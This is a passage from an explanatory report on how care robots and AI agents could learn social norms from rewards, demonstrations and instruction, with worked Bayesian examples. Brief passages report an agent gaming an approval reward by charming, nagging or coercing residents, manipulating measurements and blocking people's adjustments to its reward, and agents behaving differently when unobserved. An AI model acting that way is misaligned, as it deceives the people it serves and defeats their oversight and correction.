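Both premises are well supported. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), reviews studies in which adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Another study she cites found that learning which of two options a group prefers relies on the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms as learning which of two boxes earns points. These studies concern what a group likes, which may differ from what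 it demands. They also don't show that people learn norms through reward alone. A person who learns to knock before entering has usually seen other people knock and heard them talk about those who don't.

### Four kinds of evidence

Malle, Bello and Scheutz sort the evidence from which people learn norms into four kinds. One is explicit instruction, on a sign or in speech. Wording such as "should" or "must" can also convey how strong the norm is. They consider such instruction rare, since few laws are on public display and people may state norms aloud even less often.

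Another kind is the pattern of other people's behaviour. A newcomer to a cafeteria looks around to see whether customers clear their own dishes. Uniformity helps newcomers tell a norm from a preference. At an ice-cream stand, people queue in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many different ways.

The consequences of an action are a third kind of evidence. Every customer would rather order on arrival, so their waiting suggests that they are following a norm. An action that benefits others, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. To use this evidence, a learner has to imagine what the person gave up.

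The fourth and last kind is approval and disapproval. A customer who scolds a queue-jumper shows the offender and everyone else in earshot that queue-jumping is wrong, and the harshness of the rebuke indicates how much the norm matters. Trial-and-error learning in the strict sense uses only part of this kind, the reactions to the learner's own actions.

People don't always distinguish between these kinds of evidence and, like a robot, can mistake a habit for a norm. Heyes describes an experiment in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". Across 30 European countries, adults who thought a questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was common also tended to think it more justifiable.

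Researchers also disagree somewhat about how rare instruction is. Malle, Bello and Scheutz base their claim about speech on a study of two children's everyday conversations, and Heyes cites the same study as evidence that children learn norms through talk. Both could be right, since adults may seldom state a rule outright but still reveal their attitudes in casual remarks.

### A norm from a single action

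Three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm after seeing one person do something once. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, ran two experiments with 48 children each. In the second, an adult found some junk on the child's chair and put it in a rubbish bag. Later, an adult rummaged in the bag, laughed at what she found and made up a use for it, such as pulling a piece of bark towards her with a branch. The child had a turn, and then a puppet that had been "asleep" came back and also moved the bark, but by laying the branch on top of it.

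The researchers counted the trials, out of four, in which the child objected, showed the puppet the adult's way or told on it:

| What the child had seen | Experiment 1: tools from the adult's own bag | Experiment 2: junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| An adult showing the child the action | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger doing it on purpose nearby | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger doing it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

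Nobody praised or scolded anyone for how they used the branch, so the children had no reward from which to learn a rule. By comparison, the care robot that relied on occasional scoldings needed about 50 violations to narrow down a single norm.

Most children did not object on most trials. Those who had watched the stranger play with junk on purpose objected about a fifth of the time, although Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy to intervene. The count also includes remarks such as "Push it with this one!", which don't mention right or wrong. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, found that children relied on one cue, whether the adult treated the action as familiar. In the 2016 experiments, the adult acted as though she had just invented the action, and some children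 inferred a norm anyway.

The children were wrong, because there was no norm. Schmidt and colleagues call such children "promiscuous normativists". A care robot that learned as readily might see a nurse prop a door open with a slipper and conclude that slippers belong there. But a child's mistake like this is usually easy to correct, and starting with a guess gives a learner something specific to test.

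### Copying pointless steps

Over-imitation, the copying of actions that do nothing towards a goal, may be another sign that children learn norms by watching. In the usual procedure, described by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), an adult performs a pointless action and then a useful one that releases a reward, and most children copy both. When a puppet performs only the useful action, children often criticise it for making a mistake. Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative*, interprets these protests as enforcement of a norm. A child who merely thought the pointless action released the reward would have less reason to complain once the puppet had got the reward without it.

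In 2016, Keupp and colleagues reported that preschoolers copied pointless actions more selectively when doing so meant a material loss. This is evidence against the idea that such copying, called over-imitation, is a reflex. It is still consistent with children seeing the actions as norms, since people also break real norms when they would lose too much by following them. But when an adult has made it clear that the goal is to build a tower, children may copy the method faithfully even if they lose marshmallows by doing so.

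Other researchers explain over-imitation without norms. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found it in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and did not interact socially with the person they copied. This fits a strategy called "copy-all, refine later", in which a learner copies every step and drops the useless ones with experience. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) found that preschoolers at first copied antisocial and prosocial models equally, and preferred the prosocial ones only after realising that the task had more than one solution. Copying alone is therefore weak evidence that a child has inferred a norm, and protesting when someone else leaves out a step is better evidence.

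A learner that copies a whole behaviour and refines it later still benefits from trial and error, but needs it for less. It only has to find out which parts it can leave out, rather than discover the behaviour by acting at random. The newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' debate could have done this by dropping one feature of its messages at a time.

### How much general learning might explain

Heyes doubts that protesting three-year-olds know anything about norms. She argues that early compliance and enforcement come from learning processes that people share with many animals and also use to learn about food and toys. A toddler who gets a hug for giving away a toy becomes more likely to give again. The toddler can also learn by watching another child get a hug for giving. Rats and birds learn from one another in a similar way.

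She gives three reasons for the protests. Unexpected events tend to feel unpleasant, and the puppet's action is less familiar than the adult's. Copying adults has also brought the child approval, so a departure from the adult's way signals that approval may not come. Finally, the child has learned from experience that "No!", "Stop!" and "must" are "pushy words", which change what others do.

Familiarity alone cannot explain Schmidt and colleagues' results. The children who saw the accident protested much less than the others, although both groups had watched the same movement with the same outcome. Heyes could reply that adults have rewarded these children for copying deliberate actions but not slips. That is plausible, but it depends on each child's history of rewards, which the experiments did not measure.

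She proposes an experiment in which researchers first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If reward learning drives the protests, the children should then object when the puppet *copies* the adult. If they are applying a rule about how things are done, the rewards should make little difference.

Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), in *Don't Neglect the Middle Ground, Inspector Gadget!*, defend a position between simple learning and an inborn mechanism specialised for norms. They think norms grow out of more ordinary abilities to understand and share intentions, as when two people build something together. Heyes (2022), replying to her critics in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, grants that many studies in this tradition control for how familiar an action is, but objects that they seldom test the theory against a named rival that predicts something different.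 Her criticism applies to the 2016 experiments, which varied how the adult acted but not what the children had been rewarded for.

Adults also seem able to pick up norms through general learning. Hertz (2021) had people play a multiplayer game with computer-controlled players that followed various norms. The participants complied and adapted when the norm changed, except that a norm of actively harming others resisted change. According to Heyes, their learning showed the same biases as learning about someone's character. But the participants could see what the other players did, so they were not learning by trial and error alone.

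Heyes's account is the most favourable of these to reward, but it doesn't support the objection. Even the learning she describes in toddlers includes watching what happens to other people. She also believes that in middle childhood, children go beyond simple learning and begin to represent what others expect and to reason about what is allowed. They learn to do this largely through language, so a robot built on Heyes's model would need people to talk to it. Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story but can extract it when they explain the story to an adult. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of conversations with parents and peers about moral questions predicts how their moral reasoning develops, though this evidence is correlational, and children who reason well may simply have better conversations.

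### Knowing a norm and wanting to follow it

The objection conflates how a learner finds out what the norm is with what makes the learner want to comply. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich separated the two in a 2006 model that Heyes sets out in detail. In their model, an acquisition mechanism detects that a norm exists and infers its content. An execution mechanism stores the rule and produces the motivation to follow it and to punish those who don't. Heyes disputes their claim that both mechanisms are inborn and specialised for norms, but the distinction is useful whether or not they are.

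The care robot can know a norm without being motivated to follow it, or have the motivation without knowing the norm. Even if it is certain that residents require it to knock, walking straight in is still worth 9 to it and knocking first is worth 8.1, because the calculation doesn't include that certainty. It would need a reason to comply worth more than 0.9. If it instead wanted only to please the residents but had never seen a bedroom door before, it would walk straight in because it wouldn't know they expected it to knock.

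Artificial agents have failed in both ways. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol failed mostly because it did not know the norm, while Anchor, the troublemaker in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, had no reason to comply.

Evidence from humans suggests that rewards and punishments can change how much people comply with a norm without convincing them that it is right. Heyes cites research on people who had experienced institutions that effectively punished others for failing to give. They gave more in later economic games but were no more likely to punish players who gave too little. If they had come to believe that giving was right, one would expect them to do both.

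Rewards can also teach people to follow a norm even when they are no longer rewarded for it. Heyes imagines a child in Victorian England who learns to stand whenever an adult enters the room, because standing earns smiles and attention. After enough repetition, the child may stand out of habit. Standing may also come to feel pleasant in itself because smiles have so often followed it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Heyes's example partly answers Baum and colleagues, who argue that rewards only teach a learner to weigh following a norm against what it could gain by breaking it. But the example doesn't show that the child would still stand when strongly tempted not to.

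It is hard to establish whether people follow norms for their own sake. Sripada and Stich point to diners who tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and to players in anonymous economic games who pay to punish cheats. Heyes accepts that people are sometimes motivated to punish for its own sake, but she notes that outside the laboratory, bystanders in Western populations seldom punish at their own expense when nobody is watching. In an economic game, the experimenter is always watching, and players may want to make a good impression. Researchers who test whether AI agents obey when unobserved face a similar difficulty.

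### A reward for other people's approval

Heyes concedes in her reply that she said far too little about feelings, including the sense of obligation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain as a reinforcement learner, proposed in a 2025 essay on human social drives that the motivation to follow norms comes from an innate "approval reward". People feel it when they believe that others, especially people they admire, think well of them. They can also feel it when they only imagine this, which would explain why people take pride in good behaviour that nobody else will ever know about.

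If the care robot got 1 point from imagining a resident's approval when it knocked, knocking would be worth 9.1 points and walking in would still be worth 9, so the robot would knock even with the nurse on leave and the resident asleep. NormGym's penalty is a much cruder substitute for imagined approval, since it applies only when somebody sanctions the newcomer.

In Byrnes's account, reward motivates people but doesn't specify the norm. They still have to learn what others approve of from whatever evidence is available. The desire for approval can also lead to less admirable behaviour, such as learning to steal well to win the approval of thieves, and Byrnes connects it with status-seeking as well as norm-following.

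Heyes's account might need fewer inborn mechanisms than Byrnes's. She allows that evolution made people more sensitive to social rewards, but she thinks this sensitivity helps them learn about everything, and that conditioned reinforcement can explain the rest. The two theories predict much the same behaviour in ordinary cases, but their predictions would differ for a newly learned norm that someone had never practised or been rewarded for following. Byrnes's theory easily allows the person to feel strongly drawn to such a norm, because they only have to imagine being admired for following it.

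An AI agent has an approval reward only if its designers build one, and Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. He therefore does not conclude that ordinary RL will give AI agents human motives. If residents pressed a button to show approval, the robot would be rewarded for button presses, which a clever robot might obtain by charming residents, nagging them or forcing their fingers onto the button. People do have reward systems, but theirs may contain social rewards that a robot's lacks, a difference missing from the first premise of the objection.

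### Learning from a lifetime of experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data will not take AI much further in many fields. They say agents should learn mainly from their own experience, in streams that may last for years. They want rewards to come from measurable consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person who judges an action before seeing its effects.

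In this programme, users' feedback would still adjust which measurements the agent tries to improve. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could also notice when its behaviour causes concern or distress, and change that behaviour. A care robot that learned continuously for years could, in principle, connect a complaint with something it did the evening before. Silver and Sutton's essay is about making agents more capable in general and does not offer a theory of how agents learn norms. It is most persuasive where consequences are easy to measure. If a resident hides her annoyance, the robot has little to measure, even if it works with her for years.

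Byrnes replied that such rewards would give a capable agent a reason to manipulate the measurements or the people behind them. Letting people keep adjusting the reward, as Silver and Sutton suggest, may catch some of these problems early, but only if people notice them and the agent does not learn to prevent the adjustment.

"Experience" can also mean more than trial and error. Over several years in a nursing home, the robot would see thousands of nurses' visits and overhear a great deal of gossip.

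The accounts differ in where they give reward a role:

| Account | How the learner finds out the norm | What makes it comply |
|---|---|---|
| Sripada and Stich | An inborn mechanism infers it from behaviour | An inborn motive to follow norms for their own sake |
| Heyes, on early childhood | Own rewards, other people's rewards and familiarity | Expected rewards, habit and acts that have become pleasant |
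| Heyes, on later development | Also conversation and reasoning about expectations | Also learned emotions such as guilt and shame |
| Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy | Understanding of individual and shared intentions | A motivation to share intentions with others |
| Byrnes | General learning about what people approve of | An innate reward for real or imagined approval |
| Silver and Sutton | The agent's own experience, including feedback | A reward that users can adjust |

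The evidence from people therefore supports reward more strongly as a motive for following norms than as a way of discovering them, and even as a motive it supports only the kind of reward that people have. A designer who gave the care robot a large and dependable reward for respecting residents' wishes would still have to give it some way to learn those wishes. The three-year-olds' behavior suggests that watching someone else is often a quicker way to learn than waiting to be scolded.

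## Learning norms from demonstration

A care robot could learn norms by watching the nurses instead of waiting for a resident to complain. Suppose it has recorded a month of evening rounds in which the nurses always carried drinks the long way to the bedrooms instead of cutting through the lounge, where residents were watching a film. A program can learn at least three different things from these recordings.

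Imitation learning copies actions and outputs a policy, such as "turn left at the lounge door". Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) outputs a reward function, perhaps one that subtracts 5 points for crossing the lounge. Rule induction outputs explicit rules, each with a probability, such as "do not cross the lounge during a film".

The difference between these matters when something changes. If builders close the corridor on the left, a robot that copies has no recording of what to do. A robot with the inferred reward can plan another route around the lounge, but it will also avoid the lounge at midnight unless the reward accounts for the film. The explicit rule stops applying when the film ends. If the home moves its film evenings to the library, a nurse can find the rule and change one word.

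### How copying errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the errors of an agent that copies an expert can grow with the square of the task's length, because the agent learns only from situations the expert got into. Nurses who always knock never demonstrate what to do after bursting in on someone. If a robot trained on recordings of these nurses does burst in, the recordings no longer help it, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from anything it has seen.

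If an agent that copies demonstrations gets a fraction ε of steps wrong in familiar situations, it may make up to T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps. The table sets ε to one in a thousand and compares an agent that recovers immediately from each mistake with one that gets every step wrong after its first.

| Steps in the task | Average mistakes, immediate recovery | Average mistakes, no recovery | Upper limit (T²ε) |
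|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |

Making the task ten times longer gives the copier that recovers ten times as many mistakes, and the other about 90 times as many.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents DAgger, a method that limits a learner's mistakes by continuing to consult the expert. DAgger first trains a policy on recordings of the expert. The learner then acts for itself, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the task's length.

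The guarantee is weaker for harm than for a count of mistakes, because harm depends on whether anyone can repair a mistake. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total harm, even if the expert takes over afterwards, the extra harm over the task is at most uTε. If the robot forgets to knock, an apology might keep u small. But if the resident never trusts the robot again, u can be as large as the harm possible in the rest of the task, and asking the expert may be no better than plain copying.

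DAgger also uses more than demonstration. The nurse's answers are instruction, and the robot has to blunder into a situation before she can answer a question about it. Ross and colleagues let the expert keep control for some steps in early rounds, which would spare the residents some of the robot's blunders.

By 2024, theorists had softened the original result by counting complete demonstrations instead of errors per step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, more demonstrations reduce the chance that a suitably trained learner leaves the expert's path at any point in an episode, however long the demonstrations are. If that chance is 1%, even a learner that never recovers makes on average at most 0.1 mistakes in a 10-step episode and 1 mistake in a 100-step episode, so this limit grows only in proportion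 to the episode's length.

But robots often can't do exactly what a person does. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that robots and humans differ in their senses and bodies, so a robot that copies a person is bound to make some mistakes. It can find out which mistakes are serious only by interacting with its environment. For example, a nurse may hear from the corridor that a resident is asleep. A robot that can't hear this will sometimes knock when she wouldn't, and the recordings don't show how much that matters.

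### Rewards that depend on the context

A robot that has inferred what the nurses value can plan what to do in an unfamiliar situation. However, many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, and the one that applies may change from minute to minute. For example, a robot waiter at a party should approach guests who want a drink and keep away from those who don't. If the robot's state includes what each guest wants, there are 32 combinations for five guests and 1,024 for ten.

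*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives each norm its own small reward function. A neural network, called the activation function, estimates how much each norm matters in the current context. The agent then either combines the rewards, weighted by these estimates, or follows only the most relevant one. It learns both the reward functions and the activation function from demonstrations.

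The work per training pass grows with the square of the number of states, so leaving the context out of the state reduces the work. With five guests and, say, six reward functions, it falls by a factor of 32² / 6, or about 170. In the researchers' tests, the method's running time grew roughly linearly with the number of guests, while that of three standard IRL methods grew exponentially.

A simulated waiter learned from 500 demonstrations to serve and avoid guests much as the expert did. In a harder test, a supply car followed a marathon runner and had to join the runner at a supply point only if the runner stopped there for a break. With five supply points, the new method learned to do this and helped the runner better than the only standard method fast enough for the comparison.

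Guo and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect the context. In a nursing home they often do, because a robot that enters a bedroom may wake the resident, and a different norm then applies. The designers also chose in advance which features of a location the rewards could depend on. Like other Markov rewards, these rewards have trouble with norms about earlier events, because they depend only on the robot's current location.

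### Obligations in a supermarket

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little had an agent infer obligations without first inferring a reward. The agent watches shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If they all do the same thing in a given situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If they do different things, it treats each of those actions as permitted, and it treats anything nobody does as forbidden. It then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

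In one test, the agent had to fetch a shopping basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, it inferred a single obligatory action for 278 of 349 locations (80%), so it had little left to learn. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which lost 50 points for each norm violation, needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. On the full shopping trip, a Q-learning agent could commit more than 50 violations, such as colliding with other shoppers or leaving without paying, in a single early episode. An agent that takes only demonstrated actions commits no violations, as long as the demonstrators committed none and every action has its intended effect.

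Scheutz and Little also tried a standard inverse reinforcement learning method on the basket task. After about 50 hours, it had recovered a reward for reaching the basket and a small penalty for each step, but nothing about norms.

The comparison with Q-learning leaves out the training of the demonstrators, which were themselves Q-learning agents. They had learned what to avoid from programmed penalties, and had committed their own violations along the way. Using human shoppers who already knew the norms would avoid that training and those violations.

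Most of the 278 obligations are probably just steps on an efficient route. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their agent treats as obligatory may simply be the best one. A care robot that learned this way might treat a stretch of corridor as forbidden because no nurse had happened to walk there. If a passing trolley pushed the robot onto that stretch, it would have no permitted action, which is the same problem the copier has.

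The agent can learn more general rules by comparing two shopping trips, finding the places that both shoppers visited and checking what changed there. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Unlike a list of turns, these rules would still make sense in a shop with a different layout.

### Updating a belief about a rule

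In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) treat norm learning as weighing evidence for candidate rules. Their agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river that gradually gets polluted. A newcomer starts by giving each of 68 candidate rules a probability of 5%. These include "don't take apples from someone else's land" and "if you're a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted".

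Whenever another agent acts, the newcomer works out how likely that action would be if the agent were only pursuing its own interests, and how likely it would be if a given rule were also in force. It assumes that breaking a rule costs the agent 1 point and that agents usually, but not always, choose the more valuable action:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of action)

The newcomer then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of rules that make the observed action more likely and lower the probability of the others. Once a rule's probability reaches 95%, the newcomer obeys it.

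The same calculation applies at a bedroom door. Suppose the robot assumes that a nurse values a quick delivery as much as it does, so walking straight in is worth 9 to her and knocking first is worth 8.1.

| | Value of walking in | Value of knocking | Probability that she knocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9 | 8.1 | 0.289 |
| Rule: knock first | 8 | 8.1 | 0.525 |

The robot sees her knock. The probability of the rule becomes:

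0.05 × 0.525 / (0.05 × 0.525 + 0.95 × 0.289) = 0.087

One knock raises the robot's belief from 5% to 8.7%, five raise it to 51%, and ten raise it to just over 95%. The robot then deducts 1 point from the value of walking in, which leaves 8. Knocking is worth 8.1, so the robot knocks, even though nobody has scolded it or anyone else.

The deduction depends on the robot's own belief, so it applies even when the resident is asleep and can't complain. This answers one of Baum and colleagues' objections to rewards. But a gain of more than 1 point would still outweigh the deduction, and the designers have to build the deduction in because demonstration doesn't give the robot a motive to comply.

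Oldenburg and Tan tested the method with three experienced agents that followed five norms and never punished anyone. A newcomer that watched them for 300 steps learned 83% of the norms on average. Köster and colleagues' berry gatherers trained for about a billion steps, but their task was harder because they also had to learn how to move and find food from what they saw. The newcomer could see everything and already had a model of how its world worked, and its list of candidate norms included the true ones.

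It also learned many rules that nobody was following. On average, only 32% of the rules it adopted were among the five. Some of the extra rules were harmless, since anyone who must clean the river at 30% pollution must also clean it at 40%. The program updated each rule separately, so evidence for one never counted against a similar one. Others came from coincidences. Newcomers concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning meant they never saw anyone do so. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) likewise notes that agents using this approach may learn norms that are useless or even irrational.

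Errors can also build up when learners teach other learners. Oldenburg and Tan gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer. The population kept a ban on picking apples where few remained, even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But it lost obligations that applied to a single role, such as cleaning, even when agents lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch, and agents that were unsure of a duty often abandoned it halfway, which left newcomers even less to learn from. If a nursing home replaced its nurses with robots one at a time, and each robot learned from the nurses and robots already there, it might lose its less visible duties in the same way.

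### Habits, prohibitions and broken rules

The calculation at the door shows how rule induction would handle some hard cases, such as a habit that everyone has but nobody demands. Suppose taking the lift is worth 3 points more to a nurse than taking the stairs. The robot expects her to take the lift 95% of the time without any rule and 98% of the time with one, so each ride is weak evidence of a rule. It would still reach 95% confidence in a lift rule after 194 rides in a row. One trip by the stairs would cancel the evidence from about 32 rides, but there would be no such trip if the habit were universal.

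The robot makes this mistake much faster when a habit is inconvenient. If all the staff knocked but no resident cared, it would still infer a knocking rule after ten knocks. An unnecessary knock does little harm, but other unnecessary rules could do more, for instance if the robot refused to use the stairs when the lift was out of order.

Sometimes the only evidence of a prohibition is that nobody does what it forbids. Rule induction can still learn the prohibition if breaking it would be rewarding. If the short cut through the lounge is worth 0.9 points more than the long way round, seeing ten detours is as informative as seeing ten knocks. Li and colleagues mention a related family of methods, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers hidden limits from the behavior of experts who respect them. The language models in NormGym may have learned so little from watching others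 comply because they didn't account for what the others gave up by complying.

A robot learns little about a norm from watching people who aren't tempted to break it. A nurse who passes a resident's letter has no reason to open it, so the robot would expect her to leave it alone even if there were no norm. If opening it is worth 3 points less to her than walking on, the robot needs to see 194 unopened letters to learn the norm, as with the lift. But the robot's interests may differ from the nurse's. If it is rewarded for anticipating what residents want, it might find their letters very useful, and the nurses' behaviour would have given it almost no evidence that reading them is forbidden.

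There are many other things that nurses never do, and most of them are not forbidden. Scheutz and Little's agent treats them all as forbidden so that it doesn't have to guess which ones are. This is safe, but it prevents the agent from doing anything new.

The last case is a community that often breaks its own rule. In the door example, each knock multiplies the robot's odds that the rule exists by 1.82, and each unannounced entry multiplies them by 0.67. If nurses knock on 70% of visits, the robot needs about 20 visits to become 95% confident in the rule. If they knock on 50%, it needs about 61. If they knock on fewer than 40%, its confidence falls over time, even if the residents insist on the rule and resent every lapse.

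The result depends on the penalty the robot assumes for a violation. If it assumes a penalty of 5 points instead of 1, it needs to see only five knocks to learn the rule. But it then expects almost perfect obedience, and its belief in the rule falls if nurses skip the knock on more than about a quarter of visits. A designer would have to know how strictly people in the home follow its rules before choosing the penalty.

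Oldenburg and Tan's newcomers had a version of this problem. One of the five norms required farmers to pay cleaners in apples, but a farmer had to chase its cleaner around the orchard to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomers' average belief in that norm was only 40%. The researchers suggest that a better learner would distinguish failing to follow a rule from having no rule. What happens after a violation could help a learner tell the two apart. A nurse who walks in without knocking and immediately apologises shows that there is a rule, but a program that counts only entries and knocks would miss the apology.

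### Doing a task and showing it

The nurses in these examples are just doing their jobs. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found in two experiments that people behave differently when they are trying to teach. In one, 58 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them points, and the participants knew which. Half simply did the task. The other half knew that another person would watch their moves to learn about the colours, and would then have to use that knowledge on a different grid.

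People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it made detours across several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. Demonstrators returned to tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. In the other experiment, which had three possible goals, demonstrators were more likely to choose a route that made their goal clear before they reached it.

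Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which a teacher asks what an observer would conclude from each possible path:

P(teacher shows path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | path)^α

The higher α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the most informative path. The researchers then gave the participants' moves to a standard IRL program. It recovered the colours' true values better from showing than from doing, even though it was designed on the assumption that demonstrators are only doing the task.

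These experiments were about points on tiles, but the same advantage should apply to norms. Suppose the robot thinks "knock at every door" and "knock at closed doors" are equally likely, and expects nurses to follow the true rule nine times in ten. If every door on the round is closed, the robot can't tell which rule is true, however many knocks it observes. A nurse who is showing the robot what to do can deliberately walk through an open door without knocking. That single observation raises the probability of "knock at closed doors" from 50% to 90%.

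She can even show it a prohibition by walking up to the lounge during the film, stopping at the door and turning back. Nobody who was only delivering drinks would do that, so a robot could recognise it as a lesson and infer that the lounge was out of bounds. A robot that only copied actions might walk up to the lounge and turn back every evening.

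## Learning norms from instruction

The nurse who walks up to the lounge and turns back could save herself the trip by telling the robot, "Don't cut through the lounge while a film is on." Her instruction would also clarify whether the robot may use the short cut when the television is off, which her detour doesn't show.

### What one sentence can replace

Suppose a nurse tells the care robot on its first evening, "Knock at a closed bedroom door and wait for an answer, unless the resident has rung for help." When the robot learned only from scoldings, it needed about 50 violations to narrow down a single norm. The nurse's instruction requires none, and it applies to every closed bedroom in the building, including those the robot has never visited, but not to the linen cupboards. It also includes an exception that the robot would otherwise have to discover by waiting outside when a resident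 needed help.

A statement can still be wrong, because the nurse may be new, joking or describing her own preference. Suppose the robot initially gives the knocking rule a probability of 5%, and a nurse is 90 times as likely to state the rule when the home has it as when it doesn't. Her statement raises the probability to 83%, about as much as seven or eight observed knocks would. If a second nurse independently says the same, it rises to 99.8%.

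Instruction can make a large difference for an agent that already tries to follow the norms it knows. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in NormGym showed this when Li and colleagues told it the norm.

### A robot that learned about ownership

Robots could learn from a few spoken norms before language models became good at interpreting them. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, taught a two-armed Baxter robot which objects it could pick up, collect or throw away. They point out that if someone stops a robot from taking a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot learns from this short remark that it should leave the mug alone, that the mug is Casey's, and that Casey's ownership is the reason to leave it alone.

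The system separately stores a list of rules, such as a ban on throwing away anything that belongs to someone, a list of what people have allowed or forbidden for particular objects, and an estimate of the probability that each person owns each object. If the robot estimates a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to someone, it assigns the same probability to the rule protecting the wallet, and it leaves the wallet alone if that probability is above a threshold the user has set.

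The robot can learn rules from examples. When someone forbids it to pick up a particular object, it starts with the broadest possible rule: never pick anything up. It then adds conditions until the rule no longer forbids things people have allowed. It can also accept a stated rule, but it assumes the speaker may have left out a condition. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it", but it almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff". The robot therefore narrows a stated rule if it conflicts with earlier examples, but doesn't widen it.

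Finally, the robot can use a rule to work out who owns what:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose an agent estimates a 30% chance that a mug belongs to someone, and a nurse stops it from throwing the mug away without saying why. If the agent's only rule protects people's belongings, that probability rises to 0.3 / 0.3, or 100%. If it also has a rule that protects breakable things, and estimates a 50% chance that the mug is breakable, the probability that the mug belongs to someone rises only to 0.3 / 0.65, or 46%.

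Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five each, and nobody owned the other five. The norms were never to throw away anyone's block, never to pick up the second person's blocks and never to collect red ones. The robot had to infer these norms after learning what it was allowed to do with some of the blocks. The table gives the percentage of permissions that its rules then predicted correctly:

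| What the robot knew about owners | Examples for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of them | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| 40% to 80% sure of them | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%. When examples were few or ownership was uncertain, the learned rules often differed considerably from the real ones, even where they gave the right answers.

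Nobody stated a norm in these runs. Tan and colleagues expected that people would correct a wrong rule by stating the right one, and that the robot would then do better, but they didn't measure this. Even a robot told not to throw away other people's things would still have to find out which things those are.

In another test, the robot tried to throw away all 20 blocks, and a simulated instructor corrected each mistake. The robot made about six mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed.

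The real Baxter also showed a risk of learning from what people say. After one user stopped it by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", it refused a second user's order to throw away an object belonging to the first. It obeyed once the second user claimed to be the object's only owner. A care robot that believed every claim of ownership would give a resident's watch to anyone who claimed to own it.

### Teaching by telling and by judging

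People who teach a robot norms tend to mix instruction with evaluative feedback. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct it or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5% did both. They adapted their method to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that teachers' growing trust in the robot also affected their choice of method.

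A robot built for only one kind of teaching would therefore waste much of what people tell it. In 2022, a group at Brown University described an algorithm that accepts any mixture. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, have the robot keep an estimate of the reward function its teacher has in mind. From this estimate, the robot calculates the value of each action and then a policy, π, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability. After each piece of teaching, it adjusts the estimated reward to increase one of two quantities:

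- after an instruction: log π(instructed action)
- after an evaluation: f × log π(action just taken)

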